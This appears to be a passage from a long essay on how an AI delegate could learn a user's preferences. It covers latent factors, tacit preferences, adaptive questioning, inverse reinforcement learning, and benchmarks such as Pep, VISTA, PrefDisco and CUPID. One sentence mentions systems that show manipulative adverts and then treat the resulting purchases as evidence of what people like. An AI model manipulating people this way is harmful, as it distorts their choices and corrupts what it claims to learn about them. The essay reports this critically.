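- Value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
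- Attempts to reduce it to one principle, such as pleasure, fail.
- A description with a small part missing may lose most of the value.

For the first claim, he points to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Freedom is on the list in its own right, although it can look like a means to happiness because a little more of it often makes people happier. An AI that cared only about happiness, and had enough power, would find more direct ways to produce it that involved no freedom at all. An example of the third claim is a description of a good life that is complete except that it doesn't require anyone to be conscious to live it.

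Yudkowsky supports the second claim by arguing that most long strings of data can't be compressed much. That is true of random strings, but preferences aren't random. For example, a person who likes soup usually likes stew. We can only find out how regular people's preferences are by looking at them.

Yudkowsky and Gwern could both be right. Yudkowsky is concerned with everything an AI would need to know about what people value, and Gwern with what distinguishes one person from the rest. In a latent-factor model, most of the complexity is in the part that people share. Ana's weight of 0.5 for healthiness is a single number, but using it requires a program that can estimate how healthy a meal is, and that program may be very large. A short vector can therefore capture what is particular to Ana even if human values are complex, as long as the shared part can be learned from other people's data.

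Factors learned from many people's preferences cannot capture a preference that only one person has. Suppose Ana never buys from a certain bakery because it sacked her sister. Training finds factors that improve predictions across everyone in the data. If one person in 10,000 has this preference, a model without it is still right about the other 9,999, so no factor will form for it. Ana's compass could store a correction to that bakery's score, but it would have to learn each such exception from her separately.

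Average accuracy may not show how much such exceptions matter. If a compass is right about 95% of Ana's groceries and the other 5% includes the nuts she is allergic to, she can't let it do her shopping. Yudkowsky's third claim, about the goals of a powerful AI, seems to apply here too.

### Thousands of readable characteristics

Hidden factors may also be the wrong thing to count. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues) compares two ways of predicting what people will choose, using six large datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. One is collaborative filtering, which learns weights and loadings like those above from records of who chose what. The other is GPT-5, which had no training on the task and read item descriptions and the person's past reviews.

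Collaborative filtering needed about a million recorded interactions to match the language model. It caught up between 0.8 and 10 million interactions on Amazon and between 0.3 and 1 million on Goodreads. These are totals across all the users in a dataset, so they don't show how many of one person's clicks are as informative as one of that person's reviews. The result means that a new service with few records could do as well as one with about a million by using a language model to read what its users have written.

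Cruz and colleagues then had language models distil the text into thousands of readable item characteristics, along with each person's stated preferences about them. These predicted choices as well as the original text did. Their favoured explanation draws on the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who treated goods as bundles of characteristics. If Ana writes that a novel was too long but its humour made up for it, the shop learns something about her taste in thousands of other books, rather than just the one she bought.

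So the text can be compressed, but into thousands of characteristics rather than a few dozen. A smaller number might also have worked, since the result shows only that thousands are enough. Another advantage of these characteristics is that Ana could read one, such as "dislikes long novels", and correct it. Value profiles in prose are much shorter, but apparently less accurate as a result.

Combining text with interaction records worked better than either alone, so each contains information the other lacks. The extra benefit of text may be small for a company that already has plenty of records. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) reports that adding written taste profiles to Spotify's usual behavioural data improved a measure of next-track prediction by 0.6% and a measure of search ranking by 2.2%. The profiles had trouble with negation, which would be a problem for someone whose main request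 is to hear no more jazz.

### Taste that nobody can put into words

A review contains only what its writer managed to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) try to measure what people leave unsaid. They assembled 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements form 42 prediction tasks and come from real decisions made outside the study, such as whether an editor put an article on the homepage or how many readers voted for a joke.

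Spangher and colleagues split each preference into four parts:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + unstated part + noise and personal preference

If a person prefers papers that attract many citations, a program can check whether the experiments are reproducible, and a language model can judge from a written criterion whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. Elegance of presentation might belong to the part of the preference that is unstated.

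Three models were trained for each task to measure the stated and unstated parts of people's preferences. The first used only the results of automatic checks. The second also used a language model's scores on written criteria. The third, the full model, also used the text itself and learned directly from the decisions. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random winner above a random loser, so guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories on Reddit, the model with written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The model with written criteria therefore achieved 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292), and the remaining 43% is the unstated part.

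On average, stated criteria and checks together accounted for at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. They accounted for 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review, with humour near the top of that range, which surprised the researchers. Results varied more between individual tasks, where the share they missed reached 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Automatic checks alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task. On a mathematics forum, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (0.55 at best), while criteria such as a brief and clear argument reached about 0.65.

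The researchers may have missed some criteria. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number from 8 to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that further searching would raise it to no more than 0.668. Better judges and better wording did not close the gap either. However, no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. The unstated part is what automated methods, which drew partly on existing guides and rules, failed to express. A good fiction editor might have expressed some of it.

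When the full model and the model with written criteria disagreed about which paper was more likely to attract citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also had both models rank pools of mostly machine-written responses to the same prompt. On average, the full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the other model's ranking, while the other model's top choice was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by stated criteria therefore sacrifices more of the unstated preferences than choosing by the full model sacrifices of the stated ones. Some of this asymmetry follows from the design, because the full model uses other information in addition to the written criteria. No human judged these responses, and the researchers did not train a model to maximise either score, so it is still unknown how much a delegate would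 lose over time.

Even so, a compass that stores Ana's values in prose faces the same risk. If her profile says that she likes simple, useful presents, a delegate could find one that fits the description but that she would never have chosen. Hidden factors might capture her taste better, because nobody has to name them. A preference that people can't state may still take only a few numbers to store.

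These percentages describe taste that many people share, not Ana's own. The last term of the formula combines what is peculiar to one person with noise. To separate the two, the researchers would need to know who made each judgement, and they had that information only for peer review. They found that the unstated part tends to be larger when more people take part in a decision. One person's preferences might then be easier to put into words than a group's, but the study has no data on decisions made by one person alone.

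## Choosing which questions to ask

Even if a few dozen numbers were enough to describe Ana's preferences, we would still have to find out what they are, and the most direct way is to ask her. Comparing all 12.5 million pairs of 5,000 items at five seconds each would take her almost two years without a break. Sorting the items takes far fewer comparisons, because many results follow from earlier answers. But there are 5,000 × 4,999 × … × 1 possible rankings, and each either-or answer can at best halve the number that remain. Getting down to a single ranking therefore takes at least about 54,000 comparisons, or 75 hours at five seconds each, even if Ana never makes a mistake.

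### Shortcuts when items are related

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how to rank items with far fewer questions. It treats each item and the person as points in a space with a few dimensions, and assumes that the person prefers whichever item is nearer to her. Latent-factor scores are a special case. When Ana picks soup over pizza, we learn that her point lies on the soup side of the halfway line between them. The program adds items to the ranking one at a time and asks about a pair only if her earlier answers leave the result open. As the region that could contain her point shrinks, fewer new pairs are in doubt. An optician can similarly find the right lens among millions of prescriptions by asking "better or worse?", because the optician knows how the lenses relate to each other.

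The average number of questions is proportional to the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the number of items. For 20 factors and 5,000 items, 20 × log2(5,000) is about 250, but this is only a rough guide because the result leaves out a constant multiplier. Jamieson and Nowak's count of the possible rankings implies that no method could guarantee the full ranking with fewer than about 410 questions. Ana could still answer that many in 34 minutes.

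The program has to know every item's position in advance, so in practice it has to learn the factors from other people's answers. Ana's preferences have to fit those factors exactly, and her answers have to contain no errors. The figure is also an average, and some arrangements of items would require thousands of questions. Jamieson and Nowak offer a version that tolerates some wrong answers and finds an approximately correct ranking. The number of questions it needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of items, which for Ana means roughly 3,000 questions, or about four hours.

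The program also has to choose its questions as it goes along. If it picked pairs at random, it would have to ask about nearly all 12.5 million to be sure of the exact ranking. But a compass has to be right about the choices Ana faces, which seldom requires the exact ranking, so random questions may work reasonably well.

### What a question is worth

Most adaptive methods, which use each answer to choose the next question, follow the same steps:

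1. Start with a probability distribution over what Ana might prefer. This is the prior, and it usually comes from data about other people.
2. For each possible question, work out how likely each answer is and how it would change the distribution.
3. Ask the question whose answer should improve later decisions the most, on average.
4. Update the distribution to fit her answer.
5. Repeat until the best remaining question would cost Ana more than it gains her.

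Suppose Ana's delegate is choosing between a 6 a.m. train and a 9 a.m. train that costs €15 more. The compass gives an 80% chance that the extra sleep is worth €25 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth only €5. The later train would leave her either €10 better off or €10 worse off than the early one. On average she gains €6 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), so a delegate that didn't ask would book the later train. If the delegate asks first and Ana answers accurately, she gains €10 in 80% of cases and takes the early train in the rest, for an average gain of €8. The question is worth €2, so the delegate should ask it unless Ana would pay more than that to avoid the time and trouble of answering.

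The delegate could also ask whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat. If the compass rates the two as equally likely, her answer would remove one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.72 bits for the question about sleep. But if both trains have only aisle seats left, her answer can't affect the booking. A program that only tries to reduce uncertainty would still ask about the seat, even though asking about sleep would do more to improve the decision. The seat question might help with later trips, so its value depends on which decisions the compass is likely to be used for.

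*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference exactly, using planning tasks that a computer can solve. In one task, a sweet maker's records contain out-of-date ingredient prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best recipe. The paper measures how much a missing fact matters by the loss that remains under the safest plan, the one that does least badly whether or not the fact holds.

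The value of a fact can also depend on what the planner already knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, knowing about a 25-minute limit on each journey made no difference to a planner who had only the records, but it mattered to one who knew the other missing facts. A program that judges each question by its immediate benefit would not ask about that limit first, and might stop before asking about it at all. Looking several questions ahead would help, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

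Deciding when to stop requires a price for each question. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses the formula

U = n − k − B

where n is the number of preferences that bear on a request, k is the number of questions, and B is the number of remaining preferences that the program guesses wrong. A question therefore costs the user as much as a wrong guess. At that price it never pays to ask about an either-or preference that is unrelated to the others. A coin toss would get it right half the time, so the answer saves at most half a mistake. A question has to help with several preferences at once to be worth asking. *When to Ask a Question* also tries other prices, as a real compass would have to, because a wrong guess about salad dressing matters much less than one about a resignation letter.

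### Learning from other people what to ask

A program can infer several preferences from one answer only if it has learned which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Pep that learns this from other people's profiles before it interacts with a new user. In the paper's example, someone asks an AI assistant what to do about a headache. A marathon runner may want ibuprofen for fast relief before a race, while a pregnant woman needs to avoid it. Such a request can involve 20 to 30 criteria, including urgency, reassurance and clinical detail, but any one person cares about only two to four of them.

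Pep's model of how preferences go together is a simple regression with about 10,000 parameters. For each new user, Pep picks a criterion to ask about, uses the answer to update its estimates of all the others, and picks again. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, including criteria it never asked about. A language model then uses the profile to write the response.

In one test, two simulated users asked why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Pep first asked both about conversational tone. One strongly preferred it, so Pep asked about humour next, while the other strongly disliked it, so Pep asked about formal definitions. Pep found all three of each user's preferences. A much larger model asked both users the same five questions and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's. That model was trained by reinforcement learning, with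 a score for the final response but no direct signal about which questions had helped.

The table gives average results for four kinds of problem. A score of 0% means the response fits the user no better than a generic one, and 100% means it fits as well as one written with the full profile.

| Method | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3% |
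| Language model trained by reinforcement | 5 | 68.5% |
| Treating every user as average | 0 | 75.5% |
| Pep | 5 | 80.8% |

A baseline that treated everyone as average beat the reinforcement-trained model without asking any questions, so Pep's five questions added only about five points. Choosing them carefully helped little, since six random questions worked as well as five chosen ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the information about which preferences go together, further questions barely helped. For a value compass, a good prior may therefore matter more than a clever choice of questions, at least if real people resemble these simulated users.

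*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on real answers from 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. Its program chooses, from 131 questions, the one that should best predict the respondent's other answers. It stops when the expected improvement from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's. On average, it stopped after 8.1 questions and achieved 93.5% of the improvement in prediction that the respondent's full record would have given. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions and achieved 31.2%.

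The 93.5% is a share of an improvement that was probably small. VISTA beat the best version of the standard test by only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, and that lead was about half of the full improvement. The two methods did about equally well on a second survey, which covered opinions and beliefs about the world. So about eight questions can capture most of what a survey reveals about someone's other survey answers, but that may be a small part of what Ana's compass needs.

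### Letting a language model ask the questions

Pep and VISTA choose questions from a fixed list, whereas a language model can ask about anything. In GATE (2023), an early example, a language model asks users open-ended questions to find out what they want. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do this. The models solved problems for simulated users, who had hidden preferences about how the answers should be explained. The problems came from ten existing tests. Each model responded first without asking anything, then after a conversation of up to five turns, and finally with the user's full profile.

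In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, the response fitted the user worse after the model had asked questions. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, but making the models ask more did not help in mathematics and science. Accuracy also fell from 65.2% to 60.1% when the models asked questions. It was 61.8% when they had the full profile from the start, so most of the drop seems to come from trying to satisfy preferences and solve the problem at the same time.

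Those models are at least a year old, but newer ones also have trouble telling useful questions from useless ones. Tang and colleagues gave four recent models 43 planning tasks in which another party held facts missing from the records. Some facts changed the best plan, and others sounded just as important but didn't affect it. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. The facts concerned things like vehicles and shifts, so this is only indirect evidence about preferences. Choosing questions about Ana's preferences may well be harder, because no program can calculate exactly what each question is worth.

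Tang and colleagues also found that, when replying to a wrong plan, real people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The users in the tests of Pep and PrefDisco volunteer nothing, which is realistic, but they do answer the system's questions. Ana might misunderstand a question or reply "whatever you think", so both sets of results probably overstate how well the systems would work.

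Gwern suspects that a model simply told to interview someone will imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst, and proposes in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* to train one on ideal interviews. Nobody has recorded any, so a program would have to construct them:

1. Collect personality and morality questionnaires that record who gave each answer, preferably from people who completed many of them.
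2. Train a language model to predict the answers and to identify the respondent from them.
3. For each respondent, find the question whose answer does most to identify that person, then the best question to follow it, and so on.
4. Train the model on the resulting sequences, so that it learns to ask the most revealing question at each point.

This would produce an interviewer limited to existing questions. To get beyond them, the model would invent perhaps 10,000 people, ask them any question, and build new interviews from their answers.

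The proposal is untested, and its measure of success may be wrong. Fourteen accurate yes-or-no answers can be enough to single out one person among 10,000, since 2^14 is 16,384. If that person has completed dozens of questionnaires, identifying them gives the program all their other answers. But Ana isn't in the data, so her answers help only if people who resemble her on those questions also resemble her on everything else. In a free interview, the name of her first pet might identify her very efficiently but be no help in predicting what she wants. It would be safer to reward the interviewer for predicting answers it has not yet received, as VISTA does. The invented people are another weak point, because they can have only the preferences that the model generates.

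### Binary choices, weights and conversation

The form of a question affects how much Ana reveals and how soon she gives up. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Choice Vectors*, settled on binary choices after two other designs had failed. The first, a long questionnaire, had low completion rates. The second was a chatbot, but about 20% of users stopped after a few exchanges, and even casual conversation seemed to demand too much attention. In the final version, the user picks one of two statements, for example that sarcastic humour is fine almost anywhere or that sincere, empathetic language is better. Each choice shifts the model's settings along a known dimension.

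In a pilot, 20 people each answered about ten such questions, usually within three minutes. Between 70% and 85% thought the adjusted model's style or tone was closer to what they had asked for. This is encouraging for tone, but ten either-or answers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of people, which is not many for a compass that also covers jobs and charities. A forced choice also can't record that someone likes both sarcasm and sincerity.

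Asking people directly how much each consideration matters to them yields more information per answer. *A new online tool for valuing health states* (Schneider, van Hout and colleagues, 2021) describes the OPUF tool, which builds a separate utility function for each person, and tests it on 50 people in the UK. The tool covers five areas of health, each with five levels of severity, which makes 3,125 possible health states. Each person rates how much health someone with slight, moderate or severe problems has left, from 100% down to 0%. They then rank the five areas, give 100 points to going from extreme problems to none in the most important area, and score the other four areas relative to it.

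Suppose Ana gives 100 points to pain, 90 to mobility, 80 to self-care, 70 to anxiety and 60 to everyday activities. The total is 400, so pain has a weight of 0.25 and anxiety 0.175. If she thinks moderate problems leave 50% of a person's health and slight problems leave 90%, moderate pain with slight anxiety lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.175 × 0.1 = 0.1425. The state scores about 0.86 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (full health). Three ratings and four weights are enough to score all 3,125 states. OPUF then finds which state is about as bad as being dead, using at most six comparisons that each narrow the range.

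The survey took about seven minutes. As a check, each person also chose the state they preferred in each of three pairs, and their utility functions correctly predicted 120 of the 150 choices. The error rate was 26% when the two states had similar scores and 10% when they were further apart. However, 30 of the 50 participants gave weights that contradicted the ranking they had just made. Some may have changed their minds on purpose, as people did in earlier interviews. Direct weighting also works only for items that share features, which health states do by design but most of Ana's items do not.

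Conversation is slower, but it can turn up a consideration that nobody had listed. Ana's compass could use weights for flights and flats, binary choices for matters of taste, and an occasional open question. *GUIDE* (2026) offers a way to choose between types of question. It keeps many guesses about the person's utilities, each of which ranks the available options, and scores every question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the ranking. This ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the ranking, but it may still ask questions to settle whether an option comes fourth or fifth.

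### Where questioning goes wrong

Xu and colleagues cite research on long surveys in which respondents get tired and save effort by answering less and less carefully. Small drops in care can make a question useless. In the train example, the question about sleep was worth €2 if Ana always answered accurately. If she is right 90% of the time, it is worth only €1. At 80% it is worth nothing, because even if she says she doesn't mind getting up early, the odds that this is true only move to 50-50, so the delegate has no reason to change the booking. A compass could repeat a few questions to see how reliable her answers are, and spread the rest over several months.

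Tiredness can bias answers as well as make them noisier. In one trial of OPUF, about half the participants left the setting for "moderate" problems at its default. If a compass shows Ana its own guess and asks her to confirm it, she may accept it in the same way, and the compass could then count her agreement as evidence that the guess was right.

Rare preferences are a problem for any method that relies on a prior. If one person in 10,000 avoids the bakery that sacked Ana's sister, asking about it removes about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty on average, while a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers removes almost 700 times as much. A program that selects questions only for the information they provide will never ask about the bakery. One that takes account of the consequences can do better when the stakes are high. If there is a 1% chance that Ana has a serious nut allergy, and a wrong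 meal would do harm equivalent to €10,000, asking could be worth up to €100. But the bakery involves no such danger, and neither program can ask about a preference that its model doesn't include.

Pep's results can't show how well it performs in such cases, because Bose and colleagues removed criteria that three or fewer users shared. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for people whose answers don't fit the usual patterns and asking them more questions, which seems sensible but is untested. An open question, such as whether there are any shops she refuses to use, might bring up the bakery at once, but it might also fail because people often leave out the fact that matters.

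Sometimes the person has never thought about the case. The pregnant woman with a headache can't mention ibuprofen if she doesn't know it is dangerous for her baby, so a useful question has to give her that information first. In other cases she may have all the facts and still have no preference, and asking may create one. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *A new method for valuing health*, argue that this is normal when people judge illnesses they have never had. They interviewed 76 people face to face, showed them charts of their answers and encouraged them to reconsider. OPUF grew out of this method but dropped the interviewer to save time.

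Answers to unfamiliar questions can depend heavily on how they are asked. When OPUF's designers offered "immediate death" as an option, many people thought about the process of dying and hesitated to choose it, so the designers changed the wording to "being dead". In another early version, participants had to say in two different formats whether the worst health state was better than being dead, and 19 out of 50 reversed their answer. If Ana's relatives consult her compass about a decision like this, they will need to see the exact question she answered as well as her reply.

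## Inferring preferences from behaviour and records

Questions tire Ana, and her answers depend on the wording. Her receipts, messages and calendar avoid both problems and cover years of real choices. But a receipt only shows what she bought. To infer a preference from a purchase, a program has to assume something about how Ana makes decisions.

### From choices to preferences

The general method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it:

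1. Assume a rule by which the person turns preferences into actions.
2. For each candidate set of preferences, calculate how likely the rule makes the behaviour in the records.
3. Keep the preferences that make it most likely.

The program scores whole sequences of actions because many actions only make sense given what follows. If Ana skips lunch to catch a train, the program should infer that she wants to get somewhere, not that she dislikes eating. It infers her preferences instead of copying her actions because copying, though simpler, would repeat her mistakes and be little help in situations that her records don't cover.

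The assumed rule usually allows for some mistakes. A person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely and costly mistakes are rare. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number, β, for how consistently the person picks the better one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, she almost always chooses the option with the higher utility. Suppose Ana picks crisps over fruit on 75% of afternoons. The odds are 3 to 1, so β times the difference in utility must be about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). The difference is 1.1 if β is 1, 0.55 if β is 2, and 2.2 if β is 0.5. We can't tell which is right from her choices between crisps and fruit alone.

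This matters mainly because people are probably more careless at some times than at others. If β were the same everywhere, doubling every utility and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. Suppose Ana picks the crisps on 90% of late evenings, which is odds of 9 to 1. If she is as consistent at night as in the afternoon, she wants them twice as much at night. If tiredness halves her β, she wants them four times as much. If β doubles at night because she always reaches for the same cupboard, she wants them as much as she does in the afternoon.

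The rule also treats mistakes as random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that many mistakes are systematic, and that these distort the inference. If Ana stays up too late every night, the program will infer that she likes being tired. Some researchers have built specific biases into the rule, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated them together with the preferences. But they had to choose which biases to include in advance.

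### Want, habit or lapse

Most nights at eleven, Ana eats a bag of crisps and goes to bed later than she planned. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What Ana prefers | How she decides | What a helpful delegate would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want | Crisps to an early night | She pursues what she prefers | Keep the cupboard full |
| Habit | Neither | She follows a routine, whatever she prefers | Either, since she doesn't mind |
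| Lapse | An early night to crisps | She pursues what she prefers until she is tired, then gives in | Stop buying crisps |
| Reversal | The opposite of whatever she seems to want | She is perfect at avoiding what she prefers | The opposite of whatever she does |

The last explanation is implausible, but it shows how little the behaviour rules out. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the program already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is, which extends the habit explanation to the person's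 whole life.

More observation doesn't help. Suppose Ana's sister puts the crisps on a high shelf and Ana fetches a chair. She may want them badly, she may have a strong craving, or her routine may now include a chair. If we choose the explanation that seems most natural, we are relying on what we already believe about people.

The reversal works because two minus signs cancel. If crisps have a reward of 1 and bed has a reward of 0, someone who perfectly pursues reward eats the crisps. If the rewards are reversed, crisps get −1 and bed still gets 0. Someone who perfectly avoids reward chooses the lower reward, so they also eat the crisps. The same reversal works for any planner and any reward function.

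A delegate that has no idea which explanation is right could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals. Suppose the worst possible mistake would make Ana lose 100 points. Then whatever the delegate does, she loses at least 50 under some set of preferences compatible with her behaviour. This is a worst case, and those preferences may be absurd, but the delegate still needs some reason to dismiss them.

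### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure doesn't pick out the right one.

Some useless explanations are almost as short as a description of the behaviour itself. "Ana has no preferences and simply does these things" and "Ana's only wish is to do exactly these things" both add hardly anything to the list of things she does. A sensible explanation also has to specify how biased she is, and when. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account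 of someone's preferences would have to separate all such effects from what the person really wants.

This part of the argument is a conjecture. Critics reply that the sensible explanation, though long, might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case a search for the simplest explanation would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence against this is suggestive at best. It is mostly that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple method.

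The argument from reversal is stronger, because reversing both parts adds very little to a program's length. Under a common version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reversal takes three bits, the reversed explanation is an eighth as likely as the original, which is far too high a probability for the idea that Ana hates everything she pursues. We could explicitly ban reversals, but less obvious rival explanations would remain, such as that Ana does what she wants all day and acts by rote after ten at night.

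*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But two explanations of Ana's snacking can make the same predictions and call for different shopping lists, so her delegate can't treat them as interchangeable. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly says that the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better. The choice between explanations therefore matters when a compass has to recommend something or act for Ana, but not when it only has to forecast what she will do.

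The problem is worse if the system can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then take the resulting purchases as proof that people like the products. Ana's receipts will include some such purchases, but won't show which ones they are.

### What people assume about each other

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Ana's sister, for example, could probably tell a craving from a considered choice. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Their result therefore still allows a system to infer preferences, as long as it gets such assumptions from somewhere.

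How many labelled examples a program needs is an open question. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few are enough. If someone tells the program that one particular choice was a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, it can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information about how preferences differ from biases. Without that information from a person, the program could treat this writing as more behaviour to predict, like the speeches of a dishonest politician.

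In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The program would form a category that matched the examples but misclassified other cases. Suppose Ana labels the midnight crisps as a lapse. The program might then classify anything she does when tired as a lapse, including a long call with her sister that she would never want to give up. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct this, because the examples don't determine where the category ends.

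The assumptions also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So shared assumptions can probably rule out absurd explanations of Ana's behaviour, but they may not be enough to tell whether she wanted to do something or lapsed. Ana should probably be able to see and change the assumptions her compass uses.

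What Ana says about her own behaviour is another source of evidence. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If preferences affect both equally but biases affect them differently, comparing the two should help to reveal the biases. For example, people tend to care less about the future when they act than when they state their preferences. If Ana eats the crisps at eleven and wishes at breakfast that she hadn't, her regret is some evidence that eating them was a lapse.

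Ana's regret is useful evidence, but using it requires another assumption, that it reflects her preferences. Regret is also behaviour, and a program could explain it as just something people say at breakfast. Her approval may also be biased. With the afternoon crisps, neither what she does nor what she says matches what she would endorse after reflection, so a program can't find what she would endorse just by choosing whichever source sounds more sensible. The approach also assumes that one set of preferences underlies both her actions and her statements, which some critics of behavioural economics deny.

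A third possibility is to look at how the person reaches the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because of his confidence. The action is the same either way, but if we could see how she estimated her chances, we could tell which she wants. With a person, though, we would first have to know what the signals in her brain mean.

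### What language models assume

Large language models are trained on psychology papers and novels, so they might have absorbed the right assumptions for inferring preferences from behaviour. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta infer when either a value or a surface feature could explain a person's choices.

In one of the benchmark's cases, a user chooses between AI tools for legal work. The user always picks a tool that avoids harming people over one that corrects past errors. But the tools that avoid harm also always adapt to the user, while the others work in a fixed way. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the benchmark swaps these surface features. The model has to predict whether the user will now follow the value and pick the tool that avoids harm, or follow the surface feature and pick the tool that adapts.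 The full test used 11 values, 20 pairs of surface features and eight areas of life, including health care and finance.

The models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. The best model scored 40% and the worst 23%. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%.

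Calling the other 70% errors would be too harsh, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and some people do care more about a tool's style than its principles. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value is not always reasonable. They also checked their material with people, but the participants already knew which value the user held, so the checks don't show how often a person would choose the value in the same test. The failure after explicit instructions is harder to excuse. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

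The models did well on related tasks that named the values involved, so they seem to struggle to work out which value lies behind a series of choices. If Ana always gives to charities that admit their failures, and those charities happen to write chatty letters, her compass might start recommending charities for their chatty letters. Asking her once why she chose them could reveal more about her values than observing another 40 donations.

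### Preferences that depend on the situation

A compass can also identify a preference correctly but apply it in the wrong place. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods in papers written with Dr Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods in papers written with Dr Park, who likes them. A program that averaged the two preferences would suit neither paper.

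CUPID contains 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight past conversations and a new request. The users reveal their preferences only indirectly, by complaining about the assistant's responses until one satisfies them. The model has to work out from these complaints what the user will want with the new request. Kim and colleagues split both the real preference and the model's guess into separate requirements and measure how well the two match.

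The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found about 65% of what the user wanted, but only 49% of what it inferred was correct. When it saw only the conversations that shared the new request's context, these figures rose to 85% and 70%. So much of the difficulty was in deciding which past conversations were relevant. Among 50 poor answers from DeepSeek-R1, 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40% of its poor answers, and in another 50% it inferred preferences from the request alone.

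Writing a suitable response was much easier than working out the preference. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the real preference, its responses scored 9.6 out of 10, compared with 7.2 when it had to infer the preference from the history. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing each conversation with a summary, which helped the weaker models but did little for the strong ones, probably because summaries lose detail.

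Each simulated preference depends on only one feature of the situation, and the user mentions that feature in the request. Ana's preferences will be messier. She may want her delegate to give blunt advice about money except when she is worried about her job, and she may not mention the worry. Newer models may have improved, but real records are also much longer than eight conversations. If her compass has kept the context of each choice, it can at least look up similar situations before predicting what she wants.

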